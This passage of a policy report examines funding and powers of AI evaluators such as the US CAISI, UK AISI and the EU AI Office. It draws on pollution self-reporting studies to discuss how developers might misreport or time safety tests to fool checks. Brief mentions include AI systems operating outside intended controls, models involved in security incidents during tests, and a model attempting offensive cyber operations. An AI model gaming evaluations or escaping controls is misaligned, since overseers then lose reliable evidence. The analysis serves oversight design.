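| Less polluted | 400 | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Heavily polluted or populous | 400 | 50 | −50.9% | +0.4% |

(The researchers calculated these changes in logarithms, which exaggerates large falls. The reported drop of 50.9 per cent is about 40 per cent in ordinary terms.)

In the less polluted regions, the satellite confirmed that the air had become cleaner. In the regions with the strictest limit, plants reported a larger improvement, but the satellite detected none. The plants may have falsified their data or shifted production to boilers without monitors. Karplus and colleagues found another suspicious pattern in these regions. Some plants stopped publishing data for a few weeks, saying that their pollution controls were not working properly, and then reported much better compliance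 when they resumed.

Gaps like these are a general weakness of self-reporting. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) pointed out in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* that a regulator that tolerates missing data may give those who collect it a reason to choose when not to measure. A developer that leaves an awkward test out of a system card makes a similar choice, and readers may not know that anything is missing.

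The result for the strict regions is based on only 190 monthly observations. Its margin of error includes a real fall of about 18 per cent in the satellite data, and the fall in the plants' reports is also uncertain. Just after the deadline, the plants' own monitors in these regions showed them over the new limit about half of the time, so many plants were openly reporting violations rather than hiding them.

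Plants had a strong incentive to cheat where the limit was hardest to meet. China had historically punished false data less severely than excess pollution, so a plant over the limit could risk only the smaller penalty by altering its readings. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it set strict limits on dangerous capabilities but only light penalties for misreporting them. Developers' reports might then become less reliable just as officials began to base decisions on them. In that case, the government's legal powers would have increased its need for independent tests and for the money to run them.

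### Cleaner air on the days that count

US air monitoring provides the clearest link between a limited budget and misleading information. Many monitors for particle pollution need staff to collect filters and send them to a laboratory, so running one every day costs roughly $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. To save money, the EPA lets many sites take readings only every sixth day, on dates it publishes in advance.

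*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around sites monitored every sixth day. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The gap rose to more than 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and nearly vanished when its air had recently been good. Sites with daily monitoring had no six-day pattern, and the pattern disappeared where the EPA retired a monitor. These results are hard to explain except as a deliberate response to the monitoring schedule.

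Local governments may have contributed to the gap. The EPA judges whole counties by the monitors' readings, and a county that fails can lose federal money for roads and has to impose stricter rules on its factories. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on days when the monitors were running.

The satellite is an imperfect check because it passes over at about 10:30 a.m. and measures the whole column of air above a square ten kilometres wide, so Zou could not identify the factories responsible. The average gap is also small. But the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) later concluded that intermittent monitoring had led to underreported pollution.

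Pollution was lower on the days the monitors ran, so even accurate readings would mislead when those days were treated as typical. A developer's accurate test results can mislead in the same way if it tests a model with its strongest safeguards on and later releases an update that weakens them. The incentive to do this is greatest when the model is close to a threshold.

Daily monitoring at the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule would have added about $12 million a year to the $48 million the country was already spending on the whole network. Zou noted that random dates would also add administrative costs. An unpredictable schedule is still much cheaper than daily monitoring, and it would have removed most of the opportunity to prepare. An AI evaluator with little money could do something similar by testing released models through ordinary customer accounts, at times the developer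 does not know about. This would not work for models that a developer uses only internally.

### The missing evidence on budgets

None of these studies covers AI or follows a regulator through a change in its own budget. The case that underfunding increases reliance on self-reports therefore has to combine evidence from different settings. In US air monitoring, cost led to fewer measurements, which made the air look cleaner. In Gujarat, more inspections had little effect, but better incentives for auditors had a large one. Neither finding shows that officials trust firms more after their budgets are cut.

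The cuts at the Consumer Product Safety Commission in the 1980s cannot fill this gap, because the politicians who wanted the cuts also wanted more voluntary standards. A government-wide hiring freeze would be a better test, particularly if it happened to affect some regional offices more than others. Researchers could then compare firms' reports in each region with an independent measure, and count how often officials relied on those reports in their decisions.

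Even a perfect natural experiment of this kind would provide little evidence about AI for now, because only a few countries have a government evaluator and these evaluators deal with mostly the same few developers. If one evaluator lost half its budget, the number of tests might fall that year for many other reasons, including a change of minister or a developer's decision to withhold a model.

### What carries over to AI testing

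The findings about incentives should carry over to AI best, because they depend on who hires, pays and checks the auditor, not on anything specific to smoke or wastewater. The size of the effect may differ. More than 30 small firms competed for the audits in Gujarat, often on price, while AI auditors are fewer and have more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues thought reputation might keep auditors more honest in concentrated markets, but noted that recent American experience suggested it is not enough without public oversight.

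Repeating a random sample of results is also practical with few firms. Suppose a system card contains 50 test results and an evaluator can afford to rerun ten. If the developer has misreported five of the 50, a random choice of ten has about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it has misreported only one, the chance is 20 per cent. The developer must not know in advance which ten the evaluator will choose. Rerunning results also cannot reveal a test that the developer ran but left out of the card.

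There are too few developers for a government to copy these experiments by assigning half the developers to a new system and comparing averages. It could instead randomise which tests developers expect someone to check, and compare the reported results of those tests with the rest. This would measure how accurate the reports are, but hardly their effect on safety.

AI products also change faster than factories. In Gujarat, the engineers typically visited a plant ten days after the auditor and could assume it had changed little. An AI developer may have altered its model or safeguards in that time, and the evaluator's results could differ from the developer's for that reason alone. A fair recheck requires the developer to keep an exact copy of the version it tested and give the evaluator access to it.

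AI has no agreed measure of harm, which is the hardest problem. The auditors and the engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures, so when their readings differed systematically, the researchers could conclude that the auditors were misreporting. Two competent AI testers can get different scores from the same model because one gave it better tools or more time. A single tester can also get two scores, as OpenAI did when it counted Astra's refusals in different ways. Until testers agreed on a procedure, an accuracy bonus would be unfair and easy to game. They could agree on one sooner for a fixed set of virology questions than for a judgement about whether a model might deceive its users.

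Regulators can also measure injuries and soot, so they can eventually learn whether their checks work. The disasters that most worry AI evaluators are rare or have never happened, so an evaluator might reduce their likelihood by 9 per cent, as inspectors reduced injuries in California, and be unable to prove it to the legislators who set its budget.

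## The US testing centre: its money, its tasks and what it stopped doing

The US Commerce Department set up CAISI in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. The centre was originally called the AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 it had a small budget, a growing list of tasks and no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing some of its findings. Lack of money explains some of these problems much better than others.

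### What Congress has provided

Congress gives NIST a lump sum for research, and a statement accompanying the law directs how NIST should divide part of it. For fiscal year 2026, the statement set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work. Of this, "up to $10,000,000" was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, so NIST could have given CAISI less.

CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has campaigned for more CAISI funding, counted half of the loan towards 2026 and estimated the centre's resources that year at about $15 million.

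| Fiscal year | Amount for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | $10 million in total | Loan |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| 2027 | $27 million | President's request |
| 2027 | Up to $15 million | House committee's spending bill |
| 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Authorisation that a House committee approved |
| Various | $100 million a year | Authorisation in a draft bill and a withdrawn amendment |

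The $10 million ceiling for 2026 is the only appropriation in the table that has become law. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release five of its spending bills until 12 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee wants NIST and two other science agencies to support.

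NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests an increase of $16 million over a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal (2026) gave the total as $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*, apparently because they included an inflation adjustment of about $1 million for all of NIST's AI work.

The House bill would at most keep CAISI's resources level. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered the centre up to $15 million, 50% more than its 2026 appropriation, but the increase would just replace the loan, which covered only 2025 and 2026. The committee also told NIST to use part of the money for grants to improve the security of AI chips and verify their location. If Congress instead repeated the $10 million appropriation, CAISI would lose a third of its resources.

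With the budget increase, NIST expected to publish eight test reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, NIST expected to publish four in 2027 and five a year from 2029. This is the most direct official statement that CAISI's budget affects how many public tests it can produce, though NIST was asking for the money and so had a reason to make the difference look large.

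### New tasks without new money

In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew the amendment.

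Members did add to those responsibilities, approving by voice vote amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and tracking AI systems that do AI research. They withdrew amendments that would have lifted a cap on hiring technical experts and authorised money to repay loans. The committee thus widened the gap between CAISI's tasks and its funding, although most members may have wanted to close it. The chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but worried about the bill's chances of progress. Obernolte conceded that nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI needed.

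A separate draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would also authorise $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that most Democrats found a provision to override state AI laws too broad, which left the draft almost no chance of passing in that Congress. Disagreement over another policy can therefore hold back an evaluator's funding even when both parties support that funding.

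### How much would an adequate centre cost?

IFP has published the most detailed estimate of how much funding CAISI needs. IFP is an advocate, but it explained enough of its method for others to check parts of the estimate. It took the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given CAISI, grouped them into four workstreams and priced two versions of the centre. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million.

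| Workstream | Cost if equipped | What the limited version would do |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Hire experts, but run no hackathons and do no joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | Develop basic tests and baseline standards |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7 million | Test new models for the most serious risks |
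| Share findings and work with industry | $10.2 million | Hold meetings twice a year and send a small team to standards bodies |

The four workstreams add up to $52 million. IFP then added leaders and support staff, at one for every six to ten technical employees, and 10 per cent for other overheads. On top of that, it added 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. Those rules give a total of roughly $74 million to $79 million, a little below IFP's upper figure of $84 million.

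Most of the cost is staff. IFP multiplied a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, which gives about $350,000 per employee. It acknowledged that a flat rate overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff.

NIST's request implies lower pay. The 34 posts it wanted to add for CAISI had an average salary of about $146,000, and the best paid would earn $169,279. But only about a third of the $16 million was for pay and benefits, with the rest for items such as research contracts, equipment and communications. The whole request comes to about $472,000 per post. IFP's comparable figure, including its allowances for overheads, contracts and computing, is about $454,000. The two estimates of the cost of an additional employee are close, although both come from organisations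 that wanted CAISI to grow.

The number of employees is harder to defend. The four workstreams imply about 150 technical staff at $350,000 each. IFP based its numbers on conversations with members of leading evaluation organisations and comparisons with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. It then noted that the resulting budget was similar to those of peer bodies, but a model based partly on UK AISI's staffing was likely to produce a budget like UK AISI's.

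IFP also calculated that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's spending on its evaluator as a share of the government budget. This comparison is a poor guide to how much the US needs to spend, because testing a model costs about the same whichever government does it, and the US does not have ten times as many frontier models to test as the UK.

The allowance for computing, about $5.7 million a year for the equipped centre and $1.8 million for the limited one, may be too low. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, OpenAI's 200,000-hour search for jailbreaks in Astra would cost $400,000, so four such searches would use most of the limited centre's allowance for the year. IFP set the allowance as a fixed share of staff costs, but the amount CAISI needs depends more on how many models it tests, how thoroughly it tests them and whether developers let it use their computers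 for free.

The $84 million also covers much more than testing, including analysis of how other countries use AI, work on international standards and help for a new centre where companies would share reports of AI-enabled attacks. The Action Plan recommends these tasks but, as IFP noted, does not legally require CAISI to do them. Being unable to afford hackathons, for example, would not in itself force an evaluator to rely on developers' system cards.

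The limited version is the better benchmark for judging reliance on developers because it includes testing new American and foreign models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, roughly $11 million less than that version would need. The administration's 2027 request would close the gap, but the House bill would leave it almost unchanged.

### Unspent money in 2025

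NIST's budget tables suggest that money was not the only constraint on its AI work. Congress appropriated $51 million for this work in 2025, but NIST committed only $38.2 million, or 75 per cent, compared with 97 per cent in its quantum programme and 98 per cent in its biotechnology programme. NIST planned to commit about $70 million to AI in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, so it presumably carried most of the uncommitted money forward.

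Trouble hiring AI specialists in particular does not obviously explain this, because NIST had 67 full-time equivalent staff for 81 authorised AI posts, about the same proportion as in the other two programmes. Slow contracts or uncertainty about what a new administration wanted could explain it.

The tables do not separate CAISI from the rest of NIST's AI work. The centre may have spent everything it had while other projects spent less than planned. In that case, part of its shortage came from how officials divided the money rather than from the total Congress provided.

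IFP thought the administration could fix the shortage by moving money from elsewhere in NIST, where leaders have considerable discretion. But Congress capped CAISI's share for 2026 and, according to Federal Budget IQ, required agencies to get the appropriations committees' approval before shifting money away from listed programmes. The administration could have asked for approval, and if it did not, the small budget was partly its own choice. That would make it harder to treat the budget as an independent cause of anything else the administration did to CAISI.

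### What CAISI tests

According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the centre access to their models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026. The companies agreed to provide versions with few or no guardrails. Testers using these versions do not have to guess what a model could do if it did not refuse, as OpenAI had to with Astra.

Three large companies therefore opened their models to CAISI in a year when its appropriation was at most $10 million, so access grew without much money. But the agreements also increased the amount of testing that CAISI could usefully do and had to pay for, because five developers release far more models than two.

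Other agencies did not always share the centre's access to models. IFP reported that weeks after Anthropic released its Mythos model, the agency responsible for protecting US infrastructure from cyberattacks still could not use it. More money for CAISI would not have changed other agencies' terms of access.

CAISI has compared models on both public and private tests in its published evaluations. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on nine public benchmarks in areas such as cybersecurity, coding and mathematics, and on PortBench, an internal test in which a model translates software tools from one programming language to another. An internal test is useful because a developer cannot have trained its model on the answers.

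### Why CAISI stopped publishing some results

*White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reported that the White House, citing national security, told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (The Standing, 2026) named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials responsible. It reported that the halt would last until the administration implemented an executive order on AI security that President Trump signed on 2 June, and that companies would continue to submit models for review.

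The halt was only partial. NIST later listed evaluations of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, as well as a joint evaluation with UK AISI and guidance on responding to AI incidents. The joint evaluation covered another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations (quoted in Khanna, 2026). By then CAISI had published at least four evaluations in 2026, all four of Chinese models. NIST had forecast the same number for 2027 without extra money.

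CAISI also left out some of what it used to report about those models. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, complained that it no longer published findings on their propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

A lack of money does not explain this pattern. CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in May and received the instruction in June, in the middle of the same fiscal year. Once staff have finished a test, writing a public summary costs much less than running the test did. Two months before the White House halted publication, NIST had asked Congress for $5 million for research on frontier models and "the publishing of evaluations".

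The security argument has some force, because a detailed account of how testers got an American model to help with hacking could guide attackers. OpenAI withheld parts of its own browser test for the same reason. Findings about censorship in a Chinese model seem less useful to an attacker. CAISI could also publish a score or a general conclusion and keep the method secret. Objections came from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 30 June to ask that CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

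Since the halt, officials who see CAISI's confidential results can still compare them with a developer's system card, but most members of Congress, state regulators, researchers and customers cannot. For American models, they depend on the card and on whatever other testers publish. For an open-weight Chinese model, which anyone can download, they can read CAISI's evaluation or run their own. The US government's public evidence is therefore best for models it can test without the developer's permission.

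### Directors, departures and the White House

CAISI's leadership was unstable throughout 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that in April a new director lost the job within days, that the next resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST had been filling in since. Press reports that Khanna cited identify the official the administration dismissed as a former Anthropic researcher.

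Saving a salary does not explain why the centre's new director was fired after a few days. The resignation and the other departures are harder to interpret, because those who left have not publicly given their reasons. Pay could have contributed, since AI companies can offer much more than $169,279, the highest salary on NIST's list of new posts. The instruction not to publish could also have contributed, particularly for researchers who value open work. If pay was the main reason, staff would probably have been leaving at a similar rate before June.

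Meanwhile, the White House had been taking a larger role. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information, the commerce secretary invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI in about April. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

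The administration defends this change as a way to improve coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to those making decisions about AI. Test results are of little use if they reach decision-makers after a model is released, and the White House can call on intelligence agencies and others with expertise that CAISI lacks. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the change could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

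Kratsios's office has enough staff to direct an evaluator but could not pay for one, so the extra money would have to come from elsewhere. The office has an annual budget of about $8 million, less than CAISI's appropriation, and asked for no increase in 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. If Carpenter was right that agencies read budget changes as signals, staff who report to the president's advisers may also learn, without direct interference, which results are welcome and choose their tests accordingly.

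CAISI already had divided aims before these changes. NIST justified its request for more money partly by saying it would speed up "global adoption of American AI", but the centre is also supposed to find faults in American AI. As with the Atomic Energy Commission, a larger budget would not settle which aim comes first, and White House control could strengthen the promotional one.

### Forcing Anthropic to withdraw its models

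The executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice.

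A government does not need a large testing staff to use its legal power over AI developers. In this episode, a department whose evaluator had about $15 million took a leading company's best products off the market for 19 days, using powers that Congress had not designed for AI safety. This counts against the view that a poorly funded government has to accept what developers do.

Whether the department used that power well depends on its evidence, which it has not made public. CAISI may have tested the models under its agreement with Anthropic and found something alarming, or an outside tester such as UK AISI may have done so. Officials could also have acted on Anthropic's own system card, on secret intelligence, or on concerns that had little to do with test results.

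If CAISI's tests prompted the order, a small budget was enough for at least one major decision. If the system card prompted it, the government used one of its strongest powers on the basis of a self-report and in effect punished Anthropic for its candour. Other developers would then have a reason to disclose less, as Coglianese and Lazer's planning model predicts. It also matters whether the government retested the models before 1 July or accepted Anthropic's assurance that it had fixed a problem.

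In early August, days after a deadline for setting up the voluntary reviews, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assesses frontier models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Their letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), requested the process and standards the government uses to limit access to a model, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators accepted that the government might have to act quickly against a real risk, but wanted rules that companies and their customers could understand. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework.

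More money might have made the department's response more precise. An evaluator with enough staff could identify which capability or safeguard was the problem, and officials could then demand a specific repair instead of a complete withdrawal. But the department may already have had such evidence and chosen the broader measure.

### Who wants CAISI to have more money

Support for a larger budget is broad. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories asked the House Appropriations Committee to increase funding for NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). The signatories included IFP, universities, the software company Workday and a software trade association. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, but by August OpenAI had separately asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

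OpenAI may hold this position because a developer that faces government limits on its products would probably prefer the officials behind them to have competent testers who work quickly. AI developers, unlike drug companies, did not have to wait for a regulator before releasing a product, but in June 2026 the government showed that it could remove a model from the market. It also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

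OpenAI could have other motives. CAISI has no power to fine a developer, and the Great American AI Act would fund it generously while limiting state AI laws, some of which carry penalties. A company might gladly pay higher taxes to keep CAISI well staffed if that meant less state regulation. Companies might one day fund the centre more directly. IFP supports a bill to create a NIST foundation, which could accept money from industry and philanthropists for projects such as fellowships. IFP expected Congress to keep paying for the core work, but if appropriations stayed at $10 million, donations from the companies CAISI tests could become a large share of its resources.

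## Funding and legal powers compared across countries

CAISI has a small budget and no power to fine developers, so evidence from the US alone cannot show which effects come from funding and which from legal powers. The UK gives its evaluator far more money than the US does, but no legal powers. The European Union has given its AI Office strong powers, but the office is still building the capacity to test models.

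In the table, a dash means missing data, not zero. Official figures that allow a fair comparison are scarce outside the UK and the US.

| Evaluator | Annual money | Period | Technical staff | Legal powers over developers | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million, then £60 million, plus an extra £120 million in total | 2025/26, then each year to 2029/30; no period given for the extra money | Over 100 | None | Over 30 |
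| CAISI (US) | About $15 million | 2026 | — | None of its own | At least four public evaluations in 2026 |
| EU AI Office | — | — | — | Can demand information, test models, require changes and fine | — |
| Canada's institute | C$10 million on average | Five years, announced in 2024 | — | None | — |
| Japan's institute | — | — | — | None | — |
| Singapore's institute | — | — | — | None | — |
| South Korea's institute | — | — | — | None, but a national law places duties on developers | — |

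None of the three known budgets lists testing separately from research, grants, technical standards or international coordination, so each budget is an upper limit on what that government spends on testing.

### What the UK's money bought

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* noted, not an independent regulator. DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million for 2025/26. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published plans to give the institute £60 million a year for the next four years, or £240 million in total, "to maintain current operations". The annual amount is 9 per cent lower in cash terms. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16 per cent less than £66 million did in 2025/26. DSIT called its figures a guide because it wanted to be able to move money between programmes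 and years.

By July 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). It had also signed access agreements with the major frontier developers and built Inspect, open-source software that other evaluators use to run tests.

DSIT was describing the work of its own directorate and did not say how many of the 30 tests took place before release or how long each lasted. Dividing the budget by the number of models would not give the cost of a test, because the £66 million funds all of the institute's work for one year, while the count includes every model tested since the institute was founded.

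At the $350,000 that IFP assumed for each CAISI employee, 100 technical staff would cost roughly £26 million a year, or about 40 per cent of the £66 million. The rest would have to cover support staff, computing, grants and outside research. Technical staff's share may be smaller, because British public salaries are generally lower than American ones.

UK AISI's funding did not give it a right of access to models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

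Funding may still have helped the institute win access. A developer that submits a model to a skilled tester gets free help finding its flaws, and an evaluator with ten employees would have less to offer. If funding did help, the two explanations partly overlap, and a government that cut its evaluator's budget could also lose access. The access agreements are consistent with funding having helped, but developers may also have signed them to please an important government or to head off legislation.

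### The extra £120 million

In October 2026 the Chancellor announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, and the annual budget depends heavily on that number.

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Annual budget |
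|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million |

Three years of funding from April 2027 would take the institute to the end of DSIT's current plans. Even spread over four years, the increase would raise the institute's planned budget by half.

Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the whole package at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, of which UK AISI's share was about a sixth. Another £40 million will pay for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Because that unit will deal with incidents, its budget should not be counted as funding for testing models before release.

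Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that concern had grown after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during tests. If the institute now tests more models, the reason may be partly that ministers and developers both take the risks more seriously than they did a year ago, and not only more funding.

#### Help from the companies under test

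The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits to use their models, up to twice its public funding.

Two of the companies whose models UK AISI tests will also supply much of what the laboratory, a separate public project, needs. The laboratory is not an evaluator, so this does not make the government rely on self-reports, but ministers might hesitate to quarrel with companies whose in-kind support the project depends on. Drug companies' fees to the FDA create a similar risk, but Congress protects the public share of the funding. The Treasury's announcement mentions no comparable protection if a developer withdraws its credits.

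The arrangement may still be sensible. A laboratory that needs the most capable models must get them from a handful of companies anyway, and without the credits taxpayers would pay for that access. The £200 million is also a maximum, and it probably reflects the price customers pay, which may be well above the developers' cost of providing access.

### How the rankings change with scale

A large country can spend more than a small one and still give the work lower priority, so the next table scales the three known budgets by gross domestic product (GDP), government spending and population. Rounded 2025 GDP is £3.0 trillion in the UK, $30.5 trillion in the US and C$3.2 trillion in Canada. Government spending is £1.35 trillion for the UK's whole public sector, $7 trillion for the US federal government and C$580 billion for Canada's federal government. The exchange rate for the pound is $1.34,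 as implied by Hürriyet Daily News, and the Canadian budget is about US$7 million.

| Measure, in local currency unless marked | UK AISI | Canada's institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual money (US dollars) | $89 million | $7 million | $15 million |
| Per million of GDP | 22 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Per million of government spending | 49 | 17 | 2 |
| Per resident (US dollars) | $1.28 | $0.17 | $0.04 |

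The UK ranks first on all four measures. The US ranks second in cash but behind Canada on the other three. The UK's figure is six times the US figure in cash, 23 times as a share of government spending, 29 times per resident and 45 times as a share of GDP.

Canada's position is less certain than the table suggests. In 2024 the government announced C$50 million for the institute over five years, or C$10 million a year if split evenly. It promised to expand the institute in its 2026 AI strategy, so the current figure may be higher. Part of the money supports academic research, which may not involve testing new models.

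Budget per staff member, rather than per resident, can be calculated only for the UK. Its 2025/26 budget comes to at most £660,000 (about $890,000) per technical employee. This is far more than any public salary, which again suggests that much of the budget goes on computing, research and other staff.

#### Would matching the UK cost the US $850 million?

IFP's figure of $850 million a year assumes the same share of government spending as in the UK. The same calculation with the figures above gives a much lower amount.

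1. The UK's £66 million is 0.0049 per cent of its £1.35 trillion in public spending.
2. The same share of $7 trillion in US federal spending is about $340 million.

The two totals cover different services, since British public spending includes schools, police and local councils, while American states and cities pay for most of those. Adding state and city spending brings the US total to roughly $11 trillion, and matching the UK's share of public spending would then cost about $540 million. Matching the UK's share of GDP would cost about $670 million, and matching its spending per resident about $435 million, so all three estimates are below $850 million.

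The $850 million figure follows from £66 million and US federal spending of $7 trillion only if total British government spending is about £540 billion, which is 40 per cent of the real figure. UK departments spend close to that amount on day-to-day services, excluding welfare payments, debt interest and investment. IFP may have compared this narrow British total with a broad American one, or it may have used a different budget for UK AISI.

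Even after the correction, CAISI does not look well funded, since $340 million would be about 23 times its 2026 resources. Cash amounts are a better guide to what an evaluator can do than shares of spending, which are more useful as a sign of political priority. IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million, nearly the same as the UK's $89 million.

### Europe's powers over developers

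The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, which could cause serious harm across society. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92 and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it under Article 93. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

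Among the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified in eleven jurisdictions, only the AI Office can act on what it finds. Its capacity is harder to judge. The Commission expected the office to employ more than 140 people when it set it up in 2024, but that figure is not comparable with UK AISI's 100 technical staff because it included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes the use of AI. The Commission has committed to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027, after the office's powers took effect, and can hire contractors in the meantime.

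#### Why the Code of Practice starts with the developer

The Act sets out the duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, describes how developers can meet them. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to a process in which it carries out most of the work itself.

1. It writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept.
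2. It identifies the risks of a particular model, including help with biological or chemical weapons and loss of human control.
3. It tests the model and estimates how serious each risk is.
4. It compares the results with its own criteria and decides whether to go ahead.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, with its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

The Code also calls for tests by independent outside evaluators, but it allows exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Schwab and colleagues concluded that the technical rules do not require a third party.

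The AI Office therefore begins with the developer's self-report. Article 92 reinforces this by allowing the office to evaluate compliance when the information the developer has supplied is insufficient. The office can also investigate systemic risks directly, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, but it has few testers and will probably do this rarely.

This self-report is still more useful than a voluntary system card. The AI Office receives the developer's framework and results, so officials can check whether the developer followed its own plan. They can demand more evidence and penalise a developer that gives misleading information. The process resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described, except that a developer can use its framework without the Commission's prior approval.

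The Code has a weaker legal status than its detail suggests. Developers can cite it to show that they comply with the Act, but only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance. European standards bodies draft these standards at the Commission's request, and none existed for general-purpose models by the end of July 2026. A recent amendment also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to every developer, so the Code binds only the companies that sign it, and the others have to show compliance in some other way.

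### Four countries with newer institutes

South Korea is the only other country in Schwab and colleagues' survey that legally requires developers across the economy to assess risk. Its Framework Act, which took effect in 2026, requires companies to assess and manage the risks of advanced AI. But the Act does not name any catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons, and it caps fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. In the simple audit model, a fine this small would hardly affect a large developer's decision to disclose a problem, even if the government tested every model. South Korea's safety institute has no enforcement powers of its own.

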